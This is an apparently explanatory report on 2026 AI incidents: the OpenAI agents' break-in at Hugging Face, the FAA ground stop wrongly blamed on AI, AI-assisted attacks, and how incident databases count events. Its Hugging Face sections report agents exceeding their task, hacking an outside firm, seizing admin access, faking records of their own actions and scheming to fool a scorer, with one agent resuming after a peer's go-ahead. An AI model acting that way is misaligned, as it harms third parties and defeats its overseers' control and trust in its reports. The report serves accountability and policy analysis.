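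The agents had run commands on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing workers, copied four private collections of its code and taken many of its internal credentials. They had also used a computer rented by a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and somebody's account at another firm. The only Hugging Face customer content they reached was five datasets apparently connected with ExploitGym or a similar test, according to *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign of tampering with the models it offers the public. The company had to rebuild the affected servers and replace credentials, but its disclosure doesn't give the cost.

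### Finding the attacker

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement. Its staff had used AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events and found that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack. The company did not know whose system it was, but guessed that the attacker was using either a commercial model with its restrictions removed or a freely downloadable one.

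On 17 July, OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked the company whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, one of OpenAI's security tools raised an alert about other activity by its agents. While investigating the alert, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and they warned Hugging Face on 20 July. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, so the two companies realised they were investigating the same event. OpenAI announced the connection on 21 July.

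This attribution is much firmer than any in the Minab or chatbot cases, because two companies with different interests held separate records that matched. It also easily passes the but-for test, since this break-in would not have happened without the agents.

At first, though, Hugging Face mistook the accident for a deliberate attack, which was hard to avoid because the two look the same to the victim. The security writer Bruce Schneier says that if the model had come from a Chinese company, the result would have been an international crisis. For five days, nobody outside OpenAI could have ruled out that the model was Chinese, and for most of that time OpenAI didn't know the model was its own.

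### What the agents were after

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents had little need to steal answers from Hugging Face, because within hours of setting up the message board they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any ExploitGym task. Early accounts had instead described the agents as trying to cheat. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they had searched Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test.

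But the agents had also read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained each flag and fail them if they had used the wrong method. So they looked for ways to fool the scorer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to find records from other runs of the test, which might show how the scoring worked.

OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and passed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that most of them already had the right flag and that the effort did not improve their scores.

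The evidence for this motive is the agents' written reasoning, which OpenAI records. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them far too long for a person to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to analyse them. They warn that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about and that they could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI also chose the dates, agreed the questions in advance and could remove non-public information from the report, although the researchers say the report mentions any removal that was important to their conclusions. By contrast, the NTSB did not need Uber's permission to investigate the Tempe crash. Still, the finding on motive is probably right, because OpenAI's own account supports much of it.

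The agents' goal matters for preventing another attack. If they had only been trying to get answers, OpenAI could have stopped them by hiding the answers better, but agents trying to deceive an examiner may go after anything that might help. At least 7% of the transcripts contained faked records of the agent's own actions. The fakes the researchers found were small, obvious trials, and the agents reasoned about tricking the automated scorer, not people.

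Many agents also recognised that the attack was wrong. One noted that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and paused, but continued after another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. A few others refused to take part.

### Loss of control, bad security or a bad test

Descriptions of the attack began to diverge as soon as OpenAI came forward. Fatimah (2026) used "went rogue" in the title of *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, and quoted Sam Altman calling the attack a "significant security incident". The programmer Willison (2026) called it "accidental" in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

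OpenAI has since come closer to calling the incident a loss of control, describing it as a "warning shot" and saying that the agents took dangerous actions "that no human directed". The facts support at least that description, since the agents ignored the limits of their task, organised themselves through a channel that OpenAI had not provided, and attacked a company that had nothing to do with the test. After Hugging Face shut them out, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

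OpenAI had lost track of its agents, but it could still stop them. Once staff understood what was happening, they began shutting down the tests and deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. This is far from the takeover that Paul Christiano warned about, in which nobody could stop the AI systems. OpenAI makes a similar distinction when it writes that its models are reaching a level that "could allow for real loss of control". The distinction is only partly reassuring, because a company can't stop agents it doesn't know about.

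The case for calling it a security failure rests on what OpenAI noticed beforehand.

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July alert did not grasp the significance |
| 27 June | A security tool detected agents scanning the internal network | Responders traced this to ExploitGym and advised that the test need not stop |
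| 5 July | Agents had overloaded a shared service and gained administrator control of it | Staff rebuilt the service, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual use of internal accounts | Staff began stopping the tests and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) fairly summarises this as a series of warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI had software that monitors agents' reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI says the current version of the monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI improved the monitor after studying this incident, so its claim has the same weakness as Uber's claim about its revised software.

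Hugging Face had weaknesses too, and its users had left credentials in public. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the lessons about isolating risky code and protecting credentials are old, and that only the attacker's speed and autonomy are new. In OpenAI's defence, the agents exploited flaws that nobody had known about, so no company could have repaired them in advance. This defence is weaker for the restart on 7 July than for the first escape, because staff had found two days before the restart that agents had taken over an internal service.

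OpenAI also attributes the attack partly to the test's design. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of ExploitGym but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had given persistent agents impossible work and, in some cases, enough computing budget to continue for days. It had also left out the instructions and software that surround the models in its products. When it added them in later experiments, the agents' tendency to attack outside systems fell by a factor of more than 100.

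The faulty test explains why the agents looked for another way to pass, but not why so many of them thought it was acceptable to break into another company. Agents had already behaved in similar ways in May, during training on different tasks. One needed a protein database that it could not reach, and left a note asking other agents to upload the file. Ordinary customers also often set impossible tasks, usually without knowing it. For example, if a customer asks an agent to retrieve a deleted report, the agent should say that the report is gone.

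OpenAI could probably have prevented the attack by removing the impossible tasks, turning on the monitor, training the models differently or stopping the test in June. The but-for test gives no way to choose between these. The NTSB blamed the Tempe crash mainly on the person whose job was to catch the software's mistakes. By the same reasoning, the main cause of the attack would be OpenAI's decision to restart the tests before it understood what its agents had been doing. That seems a fair way to assign responsibility, but a statement of cause that mentioned only this decision would leave out the 700 agents, much as the NTSB's left out Uber's software.

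Similar incidents elsewhere suggest that OpenAI's mistakes were only part of the problem. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported that Anthropic's models had broken into three real organisations during wrongly configured tests going back to April. Meta and Google have disclosed similar incidents, and an OpenAI agent reached a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The harm in such a case depends mainly on whether the agent read or changed anybody's records. According to The Decoder, METR had already documented dozens of incidents of agent misbehaviour across all the major AI companies. DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that all five leading models tested by the UK's AI Security Institute tried to cheat on its hacking tests, at rates of 8–14%. Most such cheating never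 leaves the laboratory, so these rates are a poor guide to how often agents will attack outsiders.

### What the law would call it

The agents' conduct at Hugging Face closely fits California's definition of catastrophic risk. They arguably both carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, and either would be enough. This was close to what the legislators had in mind, unlike the mistake at the waterworks.

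But the harm was far below the law's thresholds for casualties or property damage. If the cleanup took 50 people three months, at $25,000 a month each, it would cost $3.75 million. It would take more than 260 such break-ins to reach the $1 billion threshold, even if the state counted staff time as property damage. OpenAI's own threshold for severe harm was even higher. On the OECD's scale, the break-in is an AI incident, because it caused actual harm to a company's property, but probably not a serious one.

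California's lower tier, the critical safety incident, doesn't clearly apply either. Loss of control counts only if it kills or injures somebody. The state might have a stronger case under the rule on models that deceive their developer to get around its monitoring. That rule excludes tests designed to provoke deception, but ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking. OpenAI would answer that the agents were trying to fool a scorer, not its monitoring, and that the fakes never changed the logs its monitors see. Both arguments are reasonable, and a regulator would have to choose between them.

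Another proposal would make this harder. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes a draft bill, dated three days before Hugging Face's announcement, that would require companies to report ten or more deaths, $100 million in damage or a loss-of-control scenario, but only outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". ExploitGym was structured testing. The exception makes sense for failures that stay inside the laboratory, because companies run such tests to find them. But Hugging Face had not agreed to be part of the test, and an exception that covered the break-in there would let companies avoid reporting a kind of failure that regulators need to know about.

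Schneier asks why the authorities haven't charged OpenAI under America's main anti-hacking law, and how the case differs from the Morris worm. In 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student, released an experimental program that disabled thousands of computers, and a jury convicted him under that law. One difference is that Morris meant his program to enter other people's computers, even if he didn't mean to cause so much damage, whereas OpenAI had tried to contain its agents. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face could still sue for negligence, which doesn't require intent.

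### Measuring an event that injured nobody

Severity is the right measure of what the victims lost, and by that measure the break-in, in which a few datasets were stolen, was trivial next to the deaths of more than 120 children in Minab. But severity is a poor guide to how dangerous the agents were, because the harm stayed small largely for reasons that OpenAI didn't control.

The agents chose Hugging Face because they thought it might hold clues about the scorer, and they wanted the clues because they believed in a check that didn't exist. If they had thought the clues were on a hospital's network, they might have brought down the hospital's records system while looking for them, with the same skills and the same gaps in OpenAI's monitoring. Patients might have died, even though OpenAI would have made no additional mistake.

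The obvious objection is that almost any event could have been worse. A stolen laptop could have held the plans of a nuclear plant. If officials grade events by the worst outcome they can imagine, the grades will depend mostly on their imagination, and companies will rightly complain. Counting deaths and financial losses at least leaves less room for dispute.

Nuclear regulators have partly solved this problem. The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, which the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency helped to develop, runs from 1 to 7. An event can reach level 3 without releasing any radiation or hurting anybody if enough of the plant's safety barriers failed. Inspectors look at which barriers failed and which remained, so they don't have to guess how many people might have died.

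The same approach would work fairly well here, because an investigator could check each of the relevant facts. OpenAI's isolation failed. Its security tools worked in June and early July, but the people who received the alerts let the tests continue or resume. The monitor for the agents' reasoning was off. The models' training stopped only a few of the agents that knew about the attack. Hugging Face's own detection worked, and OpenAI was able to shut the agents down once it knew. OpenAI discovered the link 12 days after the agents got back onto the internet.

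Under a scale like this, a company that ran no monitoring would have fewer alerts on record and might look better than OpenAI, which published an embarrassing list of its own. To prevent that, inspectors would have to treat a missing barrier as a failed one. They would also need access to a company's records after an event that injured nobody, and companies would resist giving it.

For now, someone filling in the OECD's form could correctly report the Hugging Face break-in as a minor incident without mentioning that no human ordered it.

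## The flight stoppage and cyberattacks blamed on AI in late 2026

OpenAI and Hugging Face traced the July break-in to AI agents by comparing two sets of records. In November, people blamed AI for a much larger disruption before anybody had examined any records. From 3:54 pm to 8:15 pm on Friday 13 November 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, stopped flights from taking off anywhere in the country. Cyprus Mail's *NSA hit by outage as US tech disruptions mount* (2026) called it the longest halt to US air travel since the attacks of 11 September 2001.

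The stoppage affected more than 1.5 million passengers and contributed to over 18,000 cancellations in three days, according to Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026). About 3,500 aircraft were already in the air, and all landed safely.

### How SMART got the blame

Three days earlier, the FAA had extended a new $875 million AI planning tool to the whole country. SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) combines about 200 data streams, such as weather, flight paths and staffing, to predict where air traffic will get crowded. Specialists in one office near Washington study its output and send recommendations to the FAA's command centre, which relays them to controllers, according to NewsChannel 5's *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system*.

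On 13 October, exactly a month before the flights stopped, House Democrats asked the government's auditors to examine SMART. They complained that air safety staff had little say in its development, and they feared that it might "hallucinate safety-critical information". It was therefore reasonable to ask whether SMART was involved in the stoppage.

That same afternoon, Tangermann (2026) questioned in the headline of *Entire US Airspace Shut Down* whether the timing was a coincidence. A reporter had already asked Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security, the same question on live television. "We're looking at that," he said. Air Space Intelligence, the company that makes SMART, denied any connection.

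Mullin made his best-known remark when a reporter asked the broader question of whether the outage had anything to do with AI. Carr reports in *Could the FAA's AI Rollout be Connected to the National Ground Stop?* that Mullin first corrected the reporter's "AI" to "SI", presumably short for superintelligence, and then said that "you just can't rule out anything at this point". Mullin doesn't run air traffic control, and nobody yet understood the outage. He also said that evening that there was no sign so far of an attack. He was declining to guess, and his answer would have applied equally to other possible causes, such as a solar flare. But people who already suspected SMART could now point out that a cabinet secretary hadn't ruled it out.

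Officials cleared the SMART AI system that same night. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*, reported just before 10 pm that investigators had found no evidence of a cyberattack or AI interference. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said there was "no possible way" that SMART was responsible, because it only makes recommendations and has no connection to STARS or ERAM, the systems controllers use to track aircraft.

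Duffy was right, as far as anyone can tell, but his argument was incomplete. The telecommunications network that carries radar data and radio calls had failed, not STARS or ERAM. To rule out SMART, he needed to show that it could not have overloaded that network, and on the first evening nobody knew what had overloaded it.

### A router in El Dorado

Within two days, the FAA had explained most of what caused the stoppage. L3Harris, the contractor that runs the network, had been replacing an old copper line with fibre at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. When its technician switched on a new router there, equipment at a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, also began flooding the network. Older equipment received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds and became unstable, which disrupted 17 of the FAA's 22 regional control centres, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates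 Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*.

The network became stable once L3Harris had blocked the two sites suspected of causing the trouble, which is much better evidence of a cause than the timing of SMART's launch. The FAA also turned off a broadcasting function on the new routers, so the block may not have been the only reason the network recovered, but both steps implicate the same equipment.

FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford gave Congress a fuller account on 1 December, based on a preliminary root-cause analysis. A technician had first tried to install the El Dorado router on 21 October and given up. He came back on 13 November, not knowing that a fault in the main fibre line was keeping the router from configuring itself. He "ultimately forced it through", Bedford said in testimony quoted in FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator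 says*. This flooded a backup copper line with signals.

The companies disagree about who was at fault. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router and says it has asked the manufacturer for a software change. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which owns the manufacturer, said on 1 December that it had received no such request. It had earlier said that the routers "did not fail" and had worked as the installer configured them, according to IBTimes UK's *FAA Investigates Routers in Two States After Nationwide Flight Halt*. On 2 December, Duffy asked for an independent investigation of L3Harris and an audit of how the FAA had supervised it.

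The independent investigation could still shift blame among the technician, the router and the design of the network, but none of the competing accounts involves AI. The claim that AI stopped the flights was an assertion based only on a gap of three days. The gap seemed significant because the public had heard about SMART but not about a router in Arkansas. The FAA is so large that it changes something nearly every week, so there will usually be a recent change to suspect when a system breaks.

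AI was still being blamed indirectly on 19 November, when Daily Sabah's *EU confirms it was targeted in cyberattack through use of AI tools* listed the flight stoppage among outages that experts attributed to the rush to patch newly discovered software flaws, many of which AI had found. But the FAA was replacing the copper line because it was due to go out of service, and no official has linked the work to a security flaw.

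### The attack on the European Commission

By contrast, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, announced on 19 November that somebody had attacked its computers with AI. It had detected the attack on 22 October and confirmed it four days later, but said nothing in public until Politico broke the story. According to ABC News' *A cyberattack using artificial intelligence targeted the EU in October, official says* (2026), the EU had never before reported an attack using an AI tool.

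The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, called the cyberattack "an AI generated cyber campaign" and a misuse of a publicly available AI tool, according to Help Net Security's *European Commission confirms AI-generated cyberattack disrupted its systems* (2026). He would not name the tool or say who was behind the attack. Politico reported that CERT-EU, which handles cybersecurity for the EU's institutions, had identified the tool as ARTEX, a program that uses AI to find weaknesses in computer systems. Companies can use such programs to test their own defences. The FBI warned on 13 November that attackers had been using ARTEX against organisations worldwide since at least August, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026).

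The known damage is modest. Staff lost access for several days to Sysper, which handles their pay, leave and timesheets, and the attack also disrupted the system that reimburses their medical bills, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems*. The disruption lasted about ten days, and at least part of it came from the Commission's decision to take several applications offline as a precaution. That decision was probably wise, and the disruption wouldn't have happened without the attack, but the outage doesn't show that the attackers could shut anything down.

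The theft of data could matter more. Regnier said investigators had found no evidence of a breach "affecting Commission staff as a whole". That does not rule out a breach affecting some staff, and Politico reported that the attack might have compromised large amounts of personal data. Infosecurity Magazine's report omitted the words "as a whole", which made his careful statement sound more reassuring. Regnier said he knew of no ransom demand.

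The website hackingincidents.ai grades the evidence for AI's part in hacks, and here the evidence that attackers used AI is fairly strong. The Commission has the records and investigated for nearly a month before saying so. It hasn't published any of those records, so outsiders have to rely on its conclusion, whereas in the Hugging Face case two parties had matching logs.

Even if that conclusion is correct, it doesn't establish how much the AI contributed. "AI generated" suggests that the AI did most of the work, while "misuse of an AI tool" suggests that a person did. ARTEX can run several AI agents at once, so the attacker might have only entered a target, or might have approved every step. Nobody has suggested that the software chose the Commission as a target by itself, the way OpenAI's agents chose Hugging Face.

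Knowing which weakness the attackers used would help show how much ARTEX contributed. If the Commission had left a well-known flaw unrepaired for a year, a competent hacker could have got in without AI, and ARTEX only saved the attackers time. ARTEX contributed much more if it found a flaw that human testers had repeatedly missed.

An AI tool that only saves attackers time can still make a difference to who gets attacked. Suppose a gang has enough staff to attack five organisations a month by hand, and can attack 500 with an AI tool. Each break-in might be easy enough for a human, but the gang would not have had time for 495 of them without the tool, so the tool is a but-for cause of those attacks. CERT-EU seems to expect something like this, since it predicted that ARTEX would lead to "more frequent, faster, and more scalable" attacks, according to Associated Press' *A cyberattack using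 artificial intelligence targeted the EU in October, official says* (2026). Nobody but the attackers can say whether the Commission would have been attacked without AI, though as the headquarters of the EU's executive it would have been a prime target for many hackers anyway.

### Spoiled food and stolen email addresses

The evidence that AI was involved is much weaker for two other attacks that autumn. On the night of 11 October, hackers got into the controllers that run refrigerators and freezers in French supermarkets and forced them into long defrosting cycles. The Business Times' *French supermarket hack exposes cyber vulnerabilities in retail* reported that the attack affected 700 stores, and that the manager of an Intermarché in Normandy found freezers at 40°C the next morning and threw away €3,000 worth of food. Paris prosecutors said the attack had also started fires, according to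 Khaleej Times' *French supermarkets suffer refrigerator shutdown after 'unprecedented' cyberattack* (2026).

Thierry Cotillard, the head of Intermarché, estimated that the damage across France could reach tens of millions of euros, according to Volný's *Hackeři zaútočili na supermarkety. Místo krádeže peněz zničili potraviny za miliony* (2026), a Czech news article. If every store had lost what the Normandy store did, the total would be only €2.1 million. Cotillard's estimate also covers repairs, lost trade and restocking, and larger stores must have lost more food. Still, it is an early figure from one of the victims.

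Nobody has shown that the hackers used AI. Nobody has claimed responsibility, and investigators have not confirmed which flaws the hackers exploited. Danfoss, a Danish company that made some of the controllers, said most of the affected equipment was too old to receive security updates. According to UA.News' *Cyberattack raised refrigerator temperatures in French supermarkets*, specialists thought the hackers had most likely used traditional methods on devices that did not need to be on the internet.

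The same article mentions, in a passage on how AI may make attacks cheaper, that the security company Claroty reproduced flaws in Danfoss equipment in 28 minutes for $6. This may show that AI could have helped the hackers, but not that it did. Claroty also had the advantage of knowing what to look for, because it had discovered the flaws itself. The article therefore suggests only by association that AI was used in the French attack. Belgian supermarkets had similar trouble in early November, but investigators there hadn't even established that it was an attack.

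The other case involves n0n, an extortion gang that appeared in September. On 16 November, it put JPMorgan Chase, Visa and Mastercard on a list of 59 organisations whose data it claimed to have, and reportedly gave them 48 hours to negotiate. Customers of Chase, JPMorgan's retail bank, had trouble with its services the same day. JPMorgan blamed a software bug and later said the two events were unrelated. With 59 names on the list, in a week when so many companies had outages, the coincidence isn't very surprising.

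Three days later, the gang published the data, which turned out to be marketing records from outside suppliers. TechRadar's *Mastercard and Visa data leaked in breach* called it "anticlimactic". According to Singh's *Visa, Mastercard, JPMorgan customer data exposed in ransomware attack*, Reuters found more than 16,000 customer email addresses and 124 employee addresses in the JPMorgan files. All three companies said that no payment details had leaked. The leak could still harm customers, because the JPMorgan list apparently came from an invitation-only card for people with about $10 million at the bank, and fraudsters could target them.

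There is decent evidence that n0n uses AI in general. The security company SOCRadar found one of the gang's servers exposed on the internet in September, with an AI coding agent on it and entries for 154 AI models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Hackers Just Exposed Some Of JPMorgan’s Richest Customers* (2026). The gang had spent more than $7,216 on AI services by 22 October. But SOCRadar found the server well before n0n announced the JPMorgan and Visa thefts, and no investigator has published anything about how those thefts happened. That AI helped with them is a plausible inference from the gang's habits. But n0n has broken into other companies with stolen passwords and exposed access keys, according to TechRadar's *Visa confirms apparent cyberattack, hackers also claim hit on JPMorgan*, so it may not have needed AI for these thefts.

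AI hasn't obviously made the gang effective, either. By mid-October the gang had demanded $283.7 million from 93 victims, but SOCRadar checked 55 of its payment addresses and found no payments.

### When the patch causes the outage

AI may also have contributed to some of November's outages by working as intended. According to Entrepreneur's *A Wave of Tech Outages Hit 450 Million People in 6 Days*, AI was to blame because it finds flaws in widely used software, and the patches that engineers rush out then break the systems they were meant to protect.

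In October 2026, researchers using AI discovered two serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. On 21 October, the FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency told organisations to patch their systems immediately or take them offline. On 17 November, the NSA's own classified network went down. According to CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability*, Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said that PHP patches had stopped some systems from coming back up, including the NSA's. The NSA mentioned only scheduled routine maintenance. Both accounts could be true, since installing patches is a routine part of maintenance.

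It is less clear that the other outages fit. Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026) found that only the NSA's outage had an explicit public link to AI. The table also draws on Cyprus Mail and on Head Topics' *Recent Tech Outages Linked to Surge in Software Patches, Experts Say*.

| Date | What failed | Cause given | Link to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft's email and office services | A defect from an earlier network upgrade | Microsoft denies one |
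| 13 November | The FAA's network | A bad router installation | None found |
| 16 November | United Airlines | A technology failure | None stated |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | A software bug | None stated |
| 17 November | Apple's online services | An internal update | None stated |
| 17 November | The NSA's network | A patch for PHP | AI helped find the flaw |

The NSA's outage seems to fit the OECD's definition of an AI incident, which includes indirect harm, provided that a day or so without a classified network counts as harm. The OECD's form is harder to fill in because none of its indirect links fits. The only remaining option is that the AI played a secondary part, which the form classes as a direct link. That seems wrong for such a distant cause.

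Under the but-for test, the AI's discovery of the flaws was a cause of the 17 November outage if they would otherwise have stayed hidden for years, because there would have been no urgent patch, but not if human researchers would have found them the same month anyway. If researchers would have found them in 2028, the NSA might have had the same outage two years later. AI would still be a cause of the 2026 outage under the European Commission's wording, which refers to the harm in its concrete form.

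The test of material contribution gives AI a smaller role. Suppose a new scanner finds a tumour, a surgeon operates in a hurry, and the patient dies. Without the scanner there would have been no operation that day, but hardly anyone would say that the scanner killed the patient, because its result was correct and the harm came from what people did next. Similarly, AI added a lot to the pressure on the NSA's engineers, but the patch and the old systems directly caused the failure. A court could reasonably find that AI's contribution was not substantial, though another might disagree.

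Courts also ask whether the harm was a foreseeable result of the first event, or whether somebody's later choice broke the chain of causation. Here it was clearly foreseeable that people would install a patch, since that is the point of reporting a flaw, and foreseeable that some patches would go wrong. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, which had nothing to do with an AI discovery, crashed Windows computers at banks, airlines and hospitals around the world. BusinessLive's *CrowdStrike update that caused global outage likely skipped checks, experts say* (2024) reports experts' view that the update had apparently skipped proper checks. One said the company should ideally have tried it on a limited group first. A judge who thought untested patches were reckless could say that the recklessness, and not the AI's discovery, caused the 2026 outage.

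The NSA's timetable supports that view a little. Its network failed 27 days after it had told everyone else to patch immediately, which should have left time for some testing. But Clayton spoke of an update "about 10 days ago", so he may have meant a later patch, which the engineers would have had less time to test.

AI's role is easier to see in the total number of outages than in any single one. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year before, according to The Business Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). If each fix has the same small chance of causing an outage, and AI is responsible for the whole increase, then about 95% of the outages caused by those fixes would not have happened without AI. The same calculation gives 88% for October, using Entrepreneur's figures of about 1,400 fixes against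 170. Either percentage would be enough for a court that requires a probability above 50%, even if nobody knew who had found the particular flaw.

Both assumptions are generous to the theory. Microsoft releases many of its fixes together in a monthly update, so 20 times the fixes probably doesn't mean 20 times the risk. And the calculation applies only to outages that a security patch caused. Microsoft traced its own failure to an upgrade of network capacity, which doesn't sound like a security patch. (If it needed the capacity for its AI products, AI would be a remote cause by another route, but there is no evidence of that.)

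Counting only the outages is also unfair, because it leaves out the attacks that the AI may have prevented by finding flaws. If criminals had found the PHP flaws first, the NSA might have had a break-in instead of an outage. Engineers can also reduce the disruption from patching, because most flaws are never exploited. Of about 100,000 that researchers disclosed in 2026, attackers are known to have exploited 1,363, or roughly one in 73. Some of the others were probably safe only because people patched them, but a company that treats every flaw as an emergency takes many unnecessary risks.

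So "AI caused the NSA outage" is defensible under the but-for test but misleading as a headline. More accurately, AI has greatly increased the number of urgent changes to old systems, and one of those changes went wrong at the NSA.

### Who gains from blaming AI

Blaming AI can deflect scrutiny from people's own decisions. Mother Jones reports that the Trump administration presented the outages as a sign of America leading the effort to harden its digital infrastructure against flaws found by AI. The same administration had proposed cutting $700 million from its main cybersecurity agency, which has lost over 1,000 employees since Trump took office. There is no proof that the cuts caused any of the outages, but the administration has an obvious reason to blame the speed of AI rather than a shortage of people testing patches, because the shortage might be someone's fault.

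Victims of hacking have a similar incentive, because calling an attack "AI generated" makes it sound hard to resist. The Commission hasn't said whether the attackers used a flaw it should have fixed. Security companies sell protection against AI attacks, and several of the experts who explained the outages to reporters work for such companies or invest in technology. AI developers also gain, because a model that finds flaws faster than people can fix them is obviously powerful.

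Others benefit from denying that AI was to blame. Air Space Intelligence had an interest in defending its product, on which the FAA had just spent $875 million. Duffy was asking Congress for $50 billion to modernise air traffic control, and a failure of old equipment supported that request much better than a failure of new AI would have. Jalopnik's *Router In Arkansas Sparked FAA's Nationwide Ground Stop* complained that he had used the crisis to beg for money. Microsoft, which sells AI assistants, said that AI had no part in its outage but offered little detail.

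The denials could still be true. Duffy had every reason to clear SMART, but the later evidence supports him. A more useful test is whether a statement goes against the speaker's interests. Bedford told Congress that the stoppage had exposed a weakness in the network's design that the FAA had never noticed, an embarrassing admission for the agency's head. Clayton's explanation embarrassed the NSA, but it also fitted the administration's story about AI.

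The FAA's denial is the most convincing, partly because many people with opposing interests have argued over it. Congress made Bedford explain himself, L3Harris blamed the routers, and the routers' manufacturer blamed the installation. None of them pointed to SMART, though any of them would have benefited from doing so.

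## How AI incidents are counted

Most counts of AI incidents are based on news reports, and one of the biggest uses software to read them. Such software could list November's flight stoppage as an AI incident, because some articles that evening discussed both the grounded planes and the FAA's new AI tool. The FAA says AI had no part in the stoppage, and if that is right, it should not be counted.

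Counts of AI incidents vary enormously. The Stanford AI Index, an annual report on trends in AI, gives 362 incidents for 2025, while another count from the database it uses gives 346. The OECD's monitor counted 435 in a single month. The Loss of Control Observatory, which looks for posts on X that show AI systems acting against their users' wishes, counted more than 1,600 in 2026. Axios reported in September 2026 that company logs held "tens of thousands". All these counts can be honest, because the organisations look in different places and disagree about what counts as one incident.

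### From a news story to a database entry

Stanford takes its figure from the AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative. In August 2026, the Australian broadcaster ABC reported on a woman whose urologist had used AI software to transcribe her appointment. The software had added a false claim that she was taking illegal drugs. About five weeks later, the story appeared on the database's welcome page as incident 1695.

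An incident enters the database only if someone submits it. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) examined the database when it had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors submit incidents they come across in articles rather than searching for them, so the contents of the database depend partly on what about a hundred people happen to read.

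An editor then decides whether the story belongs. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, give editors five tests. The source must describe:

- a specific event
- an identifiable AI system, though the exact model may be unknown
- a causal role for that system
- harm, or a credible near miss, beyond ordinary inconvenience
- enough evidence to support the essential facts

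Editors use a but-for test to decide whether the AI played a causal role, and it doesn't have to be the main cause. The drug claim passes because the urologist is very unlikely to have invented it herself. The editors record public allegations without deciding whether they are true, which is why the software "reportedly" added the claim in the entry's title.

The editors count only some near misses as incidents. They count one when a cloned voice persuades a woman to send money and a bank clerk stops the transfer. They usually don't when a robot detects that it is moving dangerously and switches itself off, because a built-in safeguard prevented the harm. They could count or exclude the case of the waterworks engineer who shuts the valve in time, since Atherton and McGregor also let editors treat human operators as part of an AI system. The OECD would call both the bank case and the waterworks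 case hazards.

Next, the editor checks whether the event is already in the database. If it is, the editor attaches the new article to the existing incident as another report, and does the same for a later lawsuit, recall or apology. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the database held 5,499 reports on 1,366 incidents, or about four reports per incident. Robodebt, if it counts as AI, would be a single incident even though it involved half a million debt notices.

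Editors don't have to give an incident a severity label. The database offers several optional classification schemes, but Krawczyk and colleagues found that people fill them in inconsistently. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, report that nobody has applied any of the schemes to the whole database. In a simple count, the false drug claim and a school shooting therefore each count as one incident.

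### The OECD's automatic monitor

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor gets its material from Event Registry, a company whose software processes more than 150,000 news articles a day. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the steps:

1. Event Registry groups articles about the same happening into an "event" and tags its topics. The OECD takes those with an AI tag, about 1,000 a day.
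2. A small language model reads a summary of each event and discards those that seem irrelevant. A larger model sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
3. The models then classify each article separately, and the most common label wins. If two of three articles describe a hazard, an event that began as an incident becomes a hazard.
4. Another model takes three articles from highly ranked outlets and uses them to write the title and summary and to fill in the country, the type of harm and the severity.
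5. The software looks up the ten most similar entries already in the monitor, and a model decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

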